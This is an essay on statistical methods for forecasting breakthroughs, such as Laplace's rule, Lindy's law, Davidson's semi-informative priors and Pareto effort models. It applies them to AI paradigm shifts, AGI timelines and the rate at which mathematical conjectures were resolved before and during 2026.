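Breakthroughs in a field often come in series. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) aims to use all the past events without an arbitrary choice of how long one try lasts. It gives the example of two seismologists whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single try and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats each year as a try and gets 48% for the same period.

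Their solution begins with events that arrive at a constant unknown rate λ. For the prior they choose one that is unaffected by a change from years to months, which makes a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The probability of seeing S events in T years is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT). Combining this with the prior, and averaging the chance of t quiet years over the rates that remain plausible, gives

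chance of at least one event in the next t years = 1 − (T / (T + t))^S.

The result depends on how one counts S, and Sevilla and Erdil are not consistent about it. In one example they use Chile's three most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, in 2010, 2014 and 2015. They don't count the 2010 earthquake because the period starts with it, so it gives no information about the rate. With S = 2 and T = 12, the chance of another before 2030 is 62%. But they generally recommend adding an imaginary event, as Laplace's rule does, which would make S = 3 and the chance 77%.

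If nothing has happened since the period began, S = 0 and the formula gives a chance of zero, so something must be added to S. Adding one imaginary event gives t/(T + t) again. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using any version of the formula when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### Alexander's forecast for AI

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Lindy's law in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to estimate when AI might get its next paradigm. He listed these landmarks on the way to modern LLMs:

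| Date | Landmark |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units |
| 1967 | The multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers |
| 2017 | The transformer, the network design behind LLMs |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers |
| 2024 | Chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers |

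The transformer was nine years old, so Lindy's law gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years, by 2035. For an advance as important as deep learning, the wait so far was 16 years, which gives an even chance by 2042. If T is the wait so far, the chance reaches 25% after a further wait of T/3, since (T/3) / (T + T/3) = 1/4. That is three years for an advance as important as the transformer and a little over five for one as important as deep learning. Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs an advance of this size should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect AGI itself.

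The arithmetic is right, but the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer comes after 2053, and a 10% chance that it comes after 2107. Someone who accepts the early dates because of Lindy's law has to accept the late ones too. The next such advance might also not be the one that AGI needs.

Alexander measured each wait from a single landmark. Using more of his list with Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives very different chances of another landmark within five years:

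| Landmarks counted | T | S | Chance within five years | Chance with one imaginary event added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since about 1950: multi-layer perceptron, deep learning, transformer | 76 | 3 | 17% | 22% |
| Since about 1950: all five later landmarks | 76 | 5 | 27% | 32% |
| Since 2010: transformer only | 16 | 1 | 24% | 42% |
| Since 2010: transformer, chatbots, chain of thought | 16 | 3 | 56% | 66% |

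The highest chance in the fourth column is more than three times the lowest, even though the facts about AI are the same. A forecaster who starts in 1950 includes the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, when far fewer people worked on neural networks. Starting in 2010 leaves those years out, but it uses hindsight to choose a success as the starting point.

### If discoveries are getting harder or easier

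Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next paradigm should take longer than the last. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as they get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he thinks Lindy's law probably overestimates the wait.

Ord's mathematics shows how much this matters. He lets the hazard rate rise or fall as a power of time, with its overall level still unknown. For a wait that began with the transformer nine years ago, this gives the following dates:

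| Hazard rate since 2017 | Years from 2026 to a 25% chance | Years from 2026 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Falling with the square root of time | 7.0 | 27 |
| Constant | 3.0 | 9 |
| Rising in proportion to time | 1.4 | 3.7 |

If the extra researchers have more than made up for the growing difficulty, Alexander is right that the wait should be shorter than Lindy's law implies. If not, the 50% date could be decades away. We can't determine which is true from the nine years without a new paradigm, since all three rows are consistent with them.

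### Whether forecasters are ignorant enough

Alexander defends Lindy's law more fully in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. Even someone who knew nothing about geysers would not expect an eruption within the hour, but would think one quite likely if the last had been ten minutes ago. He recommends the law only in "conditions of true ignorance", and agrees that understanding the process is better. But he argues that people who reject the law's estimate for AI should offer a model of their own.

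That is a fair challenge to someone who asserts without giving a reason that a new paradigm is far away. But it doesn't make Lindy's law the right default for AI, because anyone who has read Alexander's list has some evidence about the timing. The gaps between his landmarks, counting from 1950, are about 17, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. We also know roughly how the number of researchers and the amount of computing have grown. Ord stresses that Gott's argument requires complete ignorance, and that any data about similar waits should change the forecast. Caves admits that such knowledge is often hard to express as a prior, but thinks it is always worth trying.

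The geyser example also depends on the walker arriving at a random time. People ask about the next AI paradigm most when AI is in the news, often soon after a big advance, so their timing isn't random. If they asked only during the first half of each wait, Lindy's law would give a median that was too early every time. This is a reason to shift Alexander's dates later, though nobody has measured by how much.

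### Who decides what is an equal breakthrough

Alexander's list is reasonable, but another writer could easily make a different one. It leaves out backpropagation, the method by which a network learns from its errors. Deep learning depends on this method, which became widely known in 1986. Someone else might drop chatbots because they are a better way of using an existing invention.

Recent years are especially hard to judge. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and few people in 2018 would have called the transformer a new paradigm. An equally important idea from 2023 might still be unrecognized, in which case the nine-year wait has already ended.

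Forecasters can reduce the problem by fixing a test in advance and asking several people to apply it separately. For example, an idea might count only if it replaces the main design in most leading AI systems. Forecasters can also report the whole range of answers instead of one. Even the lowest figure from Alexander's list, 17% in five years, supports his main point that a new paradigm could come soon. But every count in the table assumes a constant rate and a prior that doesn't favour long waits. A sceptic with a good argument for a very low rate will reject those assumptions, and recounting the landmarks won't address that argument.

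### What a count leaves out

Suppose a field makes major advances in years 10, 15, 18 and 20, each contributing half as much as the one before. Progress slows, even though the gaps between advances shrink from ten years to two and a count of breakthroughs would suggest that the field is speeding up. If the first advance is worth one unit of progress, the field gains 0.1 units a year in its first decade and only about 0.06 a year between years 18 and 20. If the halving continues, the total will never reach two units.

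The shrinking gaps in Alexander's list could have the same explanation if chatbots and chain of thought were smaller steps than deep learning. Measuring performance directly is the best check. The task lengths that METR measures were rising faster than experts expected in spring 2026, so they show no hidden slowdown. But they mostly reflect improvements to LLMs and are little help in predicting how soon something will replace LLMs.

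A yes-or-no record can also leave out progress. Davidson's calculation counts every year without AGI as the same kind of failure, whether AI programs that year could barely play draughts or could pass university exams. He lists this among the approach's weaknesses, since for some people the most important evidence is about how close we are to AGI.

By the start of November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, so under Lindy's law the chance of a proof within a year was 1 in 168. The proof came that month. One such case doesn't refute the law, but mathematicians had good reason to think the odds were better. AI had produced the new bound on matrix multiplication only a month earlier, and a formula based only on the years since 1859 leaves that out.

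## Estimates from how long similar problems took

A forecaster who knows how long similar problems took has more evidence than one who knows only the age of the problem in question. The main difficulty is finding a fair sample, which must include unsolved problems. Mathematics has the best records because the publication dates of conjectures, and of any proofs or disproofs, are usually known.

### The half-life of a conjecture

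In 2014 AI Impacts listed mathematical conjectures it found on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if resolved, when. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal used these dates in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) to estimate that conjectures have a half-life of about 117 years. At that rate, half would still be open 117 years after being posed, and a quarter after 234 years.

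Nobody knows how long the open conjectures will take, so they can't go into an average. But leaving them out makes the typical wait look too short, because slow problems are the most likely to still be open. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each open conjecture up to its present age and then drops it. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes the conjectures that reached that age unsolved, finds the fraction that stayed open, and multiplies the running estimate of the share still open by that fraction.

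Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 20, 80 and 200 years, and the other two are still open after 50 and 120 years. All five reached 20 years and four stayed open beyond that, so the estimated share still open falls to 80%. Only three reached 80 years, because one was already solved and another is only 50 years old. Two of those three stayed open, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Only one conjecture reached 200 years, and mathematicians solved it then, so the estimate falls to zero.

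The far end of such a curve can therefore depend on a single case. In the Wikipedia data, the estimate drops to zero at 750 years, and Bergal left that point out of the fit because the spreadsheet function could not take a zero.

The rest of the data closely fits a constant hazard rate. A half-life of 117 years means that every open conjecture, whatever its age, has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year (ln 2 / 117). Lindy's law would instead give 1 in 11 for a conjecture open for ten years and 1 in 201 for one open for two hundred. The two methods happened to give almost the same estimate for the Riemann hypothesis.

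A constant rate is a little surprising if mathematicians solve the easy conjectures first. Perhaps the growth of the profession has made up for the increasing difficulty, as Alexander suggested for AI, but we can't separate the two effects using the dates alone.

### Survivorship bias

A more serious problem is that the Wikipedia list may leave out old conjectures that nobody solved. A proved conjecture becomes a theorem and goes into textbooks, but a minor conjecture from 1850 that nobody settled may have dropped out of the literature. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to enter the record.

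Forgetting open conjectures can make the estimated half-life much too short. Suppose that mathematicians posed a thousand conjectures a hundred years ago and that the true half-life is 300 years. By now they would have solved about 206 and left 794 open. If people remember all the solved ones but only a third of the open ones, a list compiled today will contain 206 solved conjectures and 265 open ones. Someone working from that list would estimate a half-life of about 120 years.

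Other biases lengthen the estimate. Bergal points out that especially hard conjectures attract more attention. A question that a colleague answers within a week never gets a name or a Wikipedia page. She also suspects that very recent solutions are over-represented, and warns that the last hundred years contain few data points. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out. The figure of 117 years is based on conjectures that people remember, and could be badly wrong for conjectures in general.

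### Lists fixed in advance

The remedy is to use a list written before anyone knew the outcomes, and to count every item on it. In 1900, David Hilbert published 23 problems for the mathematics of the coming century. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for seven "Millennium" problems in 2000. In the 1660s, the chemist Robert Boyle wrote a much broader list of 24 things he hoped science would achieve.

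| List | Items that can be scored | Clearly solved by late 2026 | Partly solved or disputed | Not solved | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 37 to 156 years |
| Millennium problems, 2000 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 55 years |
| Boyle, 1660s | 24 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 140 to 460 years |

The last column gives the half-life that would leave the observed share unsolved by now, assuming that every problem on a list has the same constant chance of being solved each year. The longer figure in each range counts only clear successes, and the shorter one also counts partial and disputed ones.

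The half-life of Hilbert's problems is either well above Bergal's figure or about a third of it, depending on how one treats those that are vague or only partly solved. Max Dehn solved the third problem within months, but two others are too vague ever to be solved, so the table has only 21. The eighth includes both the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture, so the proof of November 2026 settled only part of it.

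Boyle's wishes are even harder to score. He wanted the art of flying, a reliable way to find longitude at sea and drugs that relieve pain, and people now have all of these. He also wanted a way to recover youth and a universal solvent, which nobody has found. Another wish was to cure diseases "by transplantation", but he probably meant transferring the illness to something else, so it is doubtful that modern organ transplants fulfil this wish.

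The Millennium problems are the easiest to score because each has an exact statement. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. For the next 23 years, the Poincaré conjecture was the only one of the seven that had been solved, which gave an estimated half-life of 119 years and agreed closely with the Wikipedia data. Then the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cut the estimate to 55 years. The earlier agreement was partly luck, because a single success in about 160 problem-years (seven problems, each counted for as long as it stayed open) is compatible with any annual rate from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 6,000.

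Fixing a list of problems in advance removes hindsight, but the estimate still depends on which problems the list includes. The Clay institute looked for questions that mathematicians had long failed to answer. Boyle listed what he most wanted, and some of his wishes may be impossible.

### How the rate changed in 2026

The first signs of change came from the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and in the autumn of 2025 it attracted people from outside the universities (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier, became the site's fourth most prolific commenter. He had taken six months off work in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because he saw how capable LLMs were becoming.

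Scientific American reported that AI at first helped mostly by searching the literature. LLMs also combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two cases an LLM produced an original proof with little human input. When a search finds an old solution to a problem listed as open, the wait recorded in the survival data was too long, and nobody knows how many other entries have the same mistake.

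Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that by April 2026 AI models had solved over half of the First Proof problems, research questions that mathematicians had compiled as a test. The mathematicians already had the answers, so they knew every question was solvable, which nobody can assume of an open conjecture.

In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. Mathematicians had been working on it since 1939. Fortune (2026) reported that the result arrived in the afternoon and that others had verified it by the next morning in London. Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers said he had spent considerable time on two other problems that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved at the first attempt. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* cites his earlier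 prediction that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematical research "during the next century".

All these successes are subject to the bias described above, because conjectures that AI fails to settle don't make the news. Even the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence than it seems. With six Millennium problems open and a rate of 1 in 170 for each, there was about a 1 in 28 chance that one of them would be solved in any given year. Events that unlikely happen now and then without any change in the rate.

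OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence because the number of attempts is known. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 conjectures in a year.

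This comparison is inexact because many of the 4,000 problems were less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia and may have been easier, and because some of the 372 results are partial. But only a large gap in difficulty could explain a difference of this size.

The hazard rate for a conjecture, meaning the chance that it is resolved in a given year if it is still open, is roughly the number of serious attempts that year multiplied by the chance that each one works. For most of the past two centuries there were few attempts, since only a few specialists understood a given problem and they had other work to do. A conjecture could stay open for fifty years mainly because hardly anyone had tried to resolve it. When attempts become much easier to make, both factors can change at once, and the old waiting times no longer predict the new ones.

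OpenAI's 9% also shouldn't be taken as the new yearly rate, because it comes from one model's pass through one set of problems. The roughly 3,600 problems left are those the model couldn't solve, so a second pass would probably solve fewer, while a better model might solve more. Forecasters in mathematics know that the old rate is out of date, but they don't yet have a new one. Progress has also been uneven. Live Science reports that Google DeepMind's AI found new solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but was still some distance from solving the Millennium problem about them.

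### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence have no past examples to count, but they can take a starting estimate from other kinds of problem. In 2021, Davidson did this by replacing the 50% first-year chance in Laplace's rule with one based on past cases of such problems. He called the result a semi-informative prior. It includes some information about how hard ambitious projects usually are, but deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do.

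A forecaster who uses the method has to choose four inputs: the date when serious research began, what counts as one try, the chance of success on the first try (written 1/N), and a number v that determines how fast failures lower that chance. Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, because it works like the imaginary success in Laplace's rule. After n failures,

chance of success on the next try = 1 / (N + n/v).

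Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1.

The number v measures how firmly the forecaster believes the starting chance. Suppose the starting chance is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With v = 0.1 the chance drops to 1/600, with v = 1 to 1/150, and with v = 10 only to 1/105. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 far too large, since fifty failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. He also thought that with v = 10 failures changed the estimate too little, and he preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1 and a starting chance of 1/N, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 tries, which makes N easy to interpret.

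In his central case each try is a calendar year of sustained research, the count starts in 1956, N is 300 and v is 1. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1/364 and the chance of another failure was 363/364. The chance of 16 failures in a row is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves

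chance of AGI by 2036 = 1 − 363/379 = 4.2%.

Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period. Almost all of the difference comes from the starting chance, because 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded more generally that decades of failure do little to justify a very low chance of AGI soon, although people often cite them as a reason it can't be near. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

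The starting date matters much less than it does under Laplace's rule. The central estimate rises from 4.2% to 4.8% if the count begins in 2000 instead of 1956, and falls to 2.3% if it begins in 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Davidson also considered 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since then equally gives 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. If each year is weighted by its technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 tries, and the estimate is 3.1%.

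### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson took the starting chance from four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative Davidson thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one, and above 1/3000 in any case | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
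| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class of ambitious technologies, he listed eleven past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so it has the same survivorship bias as the Wikipedia conjectures. He knew this and tried to allow for it in the cautious estimate, which assumes only a 25% chance of success within a hundred years. With v = 1, the chance of success within the first hundred tries is 100/(N + 99), which is 25% when N is about 300.

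Davidson checked the method against the technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. He assumed that ten such projects had transformative aims, and put the expected number of successes within ten years at less than 0.5. If the method gave each project a high chance, it would predict many world-changing inventions that hardly anyone expects. He put very little weight on the exact limits this check implied.

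To estimate from technologies that transformed society, he assumed that history contains two developments on the scale of AGI, and that the chance of another in any period is proportional to the technological progress in that period. This gives only an upper limit for AGI, which must be less likely in a given year than transformative technology of any kind. He admitted that AGI may have no real precedents.

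The data on conjectures were the best, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. One academic reviewer thought the conjectures were more relevant than he did. Solving a conjecture may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, but the data are still evidence of how often breakthroughs happen.

There is an awkward trade-off here. The class that most resembles AGI consists of hand-picked successes, and the class with proper records resembles it least. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. That uncertainty carries straight through to the forecast:

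| First-year chance | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson's preferred range ran from 1/1000 to 1/100.

### Mixing several versions

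Davidson was unsure which version of the model was right, so he combined several. He gave each version an initial weight, then reduced the weight of any version under which the failures so far were unlikely.

The possibility that AGI can't exist is the simplest example. Suppose it starts with a weight of 20%, and the central calendar-year version has the other 80%. The calendar-year version gave a 299/363 chance, or 82%, of no AGI by the end of 2020, while the impossible version gave 100%. Multiplying each version's weight by its chance gives 0.66 and 0.20, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 0.20/0.86, or 23%. The calendar-year version's weight falls to 77%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

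For his main estimate, he gave 10% weight to "impossible" and 30% each to versions that count calendar years, researchers' work and computing power. The three versions gave chances of about 4%, 8% and 15%. The last two are higher because research and computing were growing fast, so more "tries" would fit into the years before 2036. A rough weighted average is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%. The full calculation, which adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020, gave 7.5%, and he reported about 8%.

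His low and high estimates were 1% and 18%. He acknowledged that he chose the initial weights by intuition. He pointed out that people who could already rule out AGI in the next few years should count those years as failures too, and that assuming no AGI by 2025 would cut his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

### What reviewers and readers objected to

Davidson asked several academics to review the work before he published it. One serious criticism was that AI research is not a series of independent tries with the same chance of success each year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many of the earlier steps were missing. Davidson discussed this with two of the reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and replied with a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of success each year then starts near zero and rises for some decades. If the total chance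 within the first hundred years is kept at 25%, probability moves from the early years to the later ones, and the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

This reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. In his appendix, Davidson uses Laplace's rule to give one missing achievement a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If three are missing and independent, he puts the chance of getting all of them by then at 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Someone confident that AGI needs several unrelated breakthroughs therefore has good grounds for a much lower estimate than Davidson's, although he thought complete independence unrealistic.

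A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, doubts that it makes sense to speak of a "first trial" or to give it a probability that influences every later one, and calls the prior "useless". Davidson had already answered the objection about first trials. He treats the series of trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the years, and says that a forecaster can instead choose the probability curve directly. A first-year chance of 1/300 is then another way to express a 25% chance within a century. This doesn't explain where the 25% comes from.

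Reviewers suggested quite different reference classes, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and cheap gold from lead. Davidson said he didn't know what first-year chances these would give. Boyle's list gives a rough estimate. Between 10 and 20 of his 24 wishes came true in about 360 years, which in Davidson's formula means a first-year chance between about 1/500 and 1/70. As of 2020, that implies a 3% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036. This supports the middle of Davidson's range with a list that nobody chose with AI in mind, though most of Boyle's wishes had no research field behind them.

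Another worry raised by the same examples is that the method would also give the philosopher's stone or the coming of the Messiah a few percent. Davidson replied that in such cases a forecaster should use a lower first-year chance, an earlier starting date and a much higher weight on "impossible". This is sensible, but it means the result depends mostly on the forecaster's choice of inputs, not on the formula. A forecaster who thinks AGI resembles the philosopher's stone will choose similar inputs for it and get a tiny probability.

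Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that even a reader who trusts the calculations has to search for them. This matters here because the method's answer depends heavily on its inputs. The version of *Semi-informative priors* that Davidson published in March 2021 has a table of the main inputs in its opening summary.

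Reviewers also thought a figure like 7.3%, which appeared in a draft, was far too precise for such vague judgements, and Davidson agrees in the published text that nothing beyond the first digit means much. One reviewer objected to averaging the different versions into a single probability, because an average hides how little the forecaster knows. A forecaster would give heads an even chance both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, but the two cases may call for different decisions. The same reviewer suspected that ten clever people could easily think of further factors, such as a government hostile to AI research.

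Davidson's reply gave an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away in four of five equally weighted forecasts and near in the fifth. Preparing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average won't prepare. But not preparing gives up 2 if AGI is near, while preparing gives up only 1 if it is far away, so someone who wants to limit the worst possible regret will prepare. Davidson accepted that his estimate was only one perspective and said that comparing such rules properly would take a much more ambitious study.

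A yes-or-no record leaves out progress, a weakness that Davidson listed himself and that now looks like the most serious. The six years from 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures and lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, although in those years AI went from struggling with school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson said that people should adjust his prior for evidence of this kind, and the adjustment is now much larger than anything in the prior itself. The constant yearly chance is also harder to defend, because it gives a year in the 1950s, when hardly anyone worked on AI, the same weight as a year in the 2020s.

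## Estimates from research effort instead of calendar years

A forecaster can count the cumulative research effort put into a problem, in researcher-years, money or computing, instead of giving every calendar year the same weight. The forecast then requires estimates of how much effort the problem will need and how fast people will supply it.

### Doublings instead of years

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay has the simplest model of this kind. Each problem has a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it. The problem stays completely unsolved until cumulative effort reaches D, when it is solved all at once. Since nobody knows D beforehand, a forecaster can only estimate the probability that a given amount of effort will be enough.

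Cotton-Barratt meant the model for cases of deep uncertainty, in which no range from X to 10X holds more than about 30% of the probability. The simplest way to express such ignorance is to choose a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, and to treat every factor of ten between them as equally likely. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. It gives

chance of success by the time cumulative effort reaches z = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

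Suppose D is between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four factors of ten in that range. Each then has a 25% chance of containing D. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1 million to 10 million, although the second step takes a thousand times as much research. The returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the total adds the same amount, here about 7.5 percentage points.

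Now suppose that researchers have put in 100,000 researcher-years and failed. This rules out the two lower factors of ten, so the two upper ones share all the probability. The next doubling, to 200,000, has a 15% chance of success (log 2 / log 100). One more researcher-year has a chance of about 1 in 460,000.

The lowest plausible difficulty no longer affects the calculation, but the highest, y, still matters a great deal. If y is 1 million instead of 10 million, the next doubling has a 30% chance of success, and if y is 1 billion it has a 7.5% chance. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the upper limit for a problem that nobody has solved. With the limit fixed at 10 million, someone who had watched 9 million researcher-years fail would also have to believe that the next million were certain to succeed, when most people in that position would raise the limit.

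The Pareto distribution avoids this by having no upper limit. If effort z has failed, then

chance that the next unit of effort succeeds = α/z,

and the chance that raising the total from z to z′ succeeds is 1 − (z/z′)^α. The number α sets how quickly very high difficulties become improbable. When α is 1 and the effort is simply years of waiting, this is Lindy's law, under which a doubling of the wait has an even chance of success. When α is 0.3, a doubling has a 19% chance, and when α is 0.1 it has 7%. These chances stay the same however many doublings have already failed.

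Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, argued for a Pareto distribution partly from dimensional analysis, the principle that a result shouldn't depend on the units of measurement, and partly from Laplace's rule. These arguments support the general shape but don't determine α. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from a very broad class of solved problems. Leaving out unsolved problems would probably make the estimate too high, for the same reason that lists of remembered conjectures can make the typical wait look too short. He thought most people would find the highest plausible difficulty easier to judge than α.

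### Fields with many problems

Ignorance alone is a rather weak basis for a forecast. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt gives a different reason to expect logarithmic returns. He imagines a field with many unrelated problems, where about as many need 100 units of work as need 1,000 or 10,000. The harder problems are no more valuable on average. Solving all the problems at one level then takes about ten times as much work as solving all those one level down, for about the same benefit. If a forecaster picks a problem from such a field without knowing its level, its difficulty has a log-uniform distribution.

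He also checked whether the result depends on researchers choosing the easiest problems first. In a spreadsheet model, he gave a field 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and had researchers work on all of them at once because they couldn't tell which were easy. An extra unit of work produced about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as it had after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return on an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

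Returns held up better than expected in the smaller model because the problems were running out and the researchers could concentrate on those that remained. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in real fields, where work on old questions usually raises new ones. He excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and for those he recommends the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. A breakthrough that people have named as a goal for decades may well be such a case. It is also probably harder than a typical problem in its field, because goals become famous partly through failed attempts to reach them.

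### What happens when spending stops growing

Under the Pareto version, a year's chance of success depends only on how much that year adds to cumulative effort in proportion to what came before. If the total grows by a fraction g,

chance of success in that year = 1 − (1 + g)^(−α).

If research effort grows exponentially, the hazard rate therefore stays steady. This fits the roughly constant rate at which open mathematical conjectures were resolved during the profession's long growth.

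If α = 0.3 and cumulative effort grows by 25% a year, the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 1 − 1.25^(−0.3), or 6.5%. At this pace, the latest year accounts for a fifth of all effort so far. If funders then freeze yearly spending, the next year adds 20% to the total instead of 25%, and the chance falls to 5.3%. After ten years of frozen spending, the total has tripled, so one more year adds only a fifteenth, and the chance is 1.9%.

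| Years from now | Growing: chance in the following year | Growing: chance of success so far | Frozen: chance in the following year | Frozen: chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 28% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 49% | 1.9% | 28% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 74% | 1.2% | 38% |

The researchers in the frozen programme do as much work in the eleventh year as in the first. Their chance of success still falls by almost two-thirds, because ten more years of failure show that the problem is probably harder than it looked.

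Over the ten years, the growing programme has a 49% chance and the frozen one 28%, but the growing one costs about four times as much. Its yearly spending has to double about every three years, reaching 87 times the present level after twenty years. Few funders can sustain that growth, but a forecaster who projects a steady 6.5% chance each year is assuming that funders will sustain it.

A field's past spending matters as much as its present budget. Suppose two fields spend the same amount each year, but one has done so for 50 years and the other for four. With α still at 0.3, the older field has a yearly chance of 0.6% and the younger one 6.5%. Doubling the budget raises these to 1.2% and 11.5%, so the same extra money adds about eight times as much to the yearly chance in the younger field. Record spending on a problem is therefore little help in estimating the odds unless one also knows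 how much people had spent before.

### Davidson's count of AI researchers

In his 2021 forecast, Davidson used the same reasoning to account for the growth of AI research. When he counted each calendar year as one try, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. He then redefined a try as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI.

He justified the 1% with an equation from the economist Charles Jones for how research produces technology:

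rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes later research more productive, and negative if ideas get harder to find. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate, so Davidson assumed that φ is less than 1. Solving the equation gives A = k × R^m, where R is the total of researcher-years so far, k is a constant and m is 1/(1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0.5, m is 2, and a 1% increase in R raises A by about 2%.

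The last step is to assume that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which implies that every 1% increase in researcher-years does too. The result depends mostly on this assumption, which nearly restates the idea that nobody knows the difficulty to within a factor of ten. The equation adds a reason to think that the same pattern holds whether earlier discoveries help or hinder later ones.

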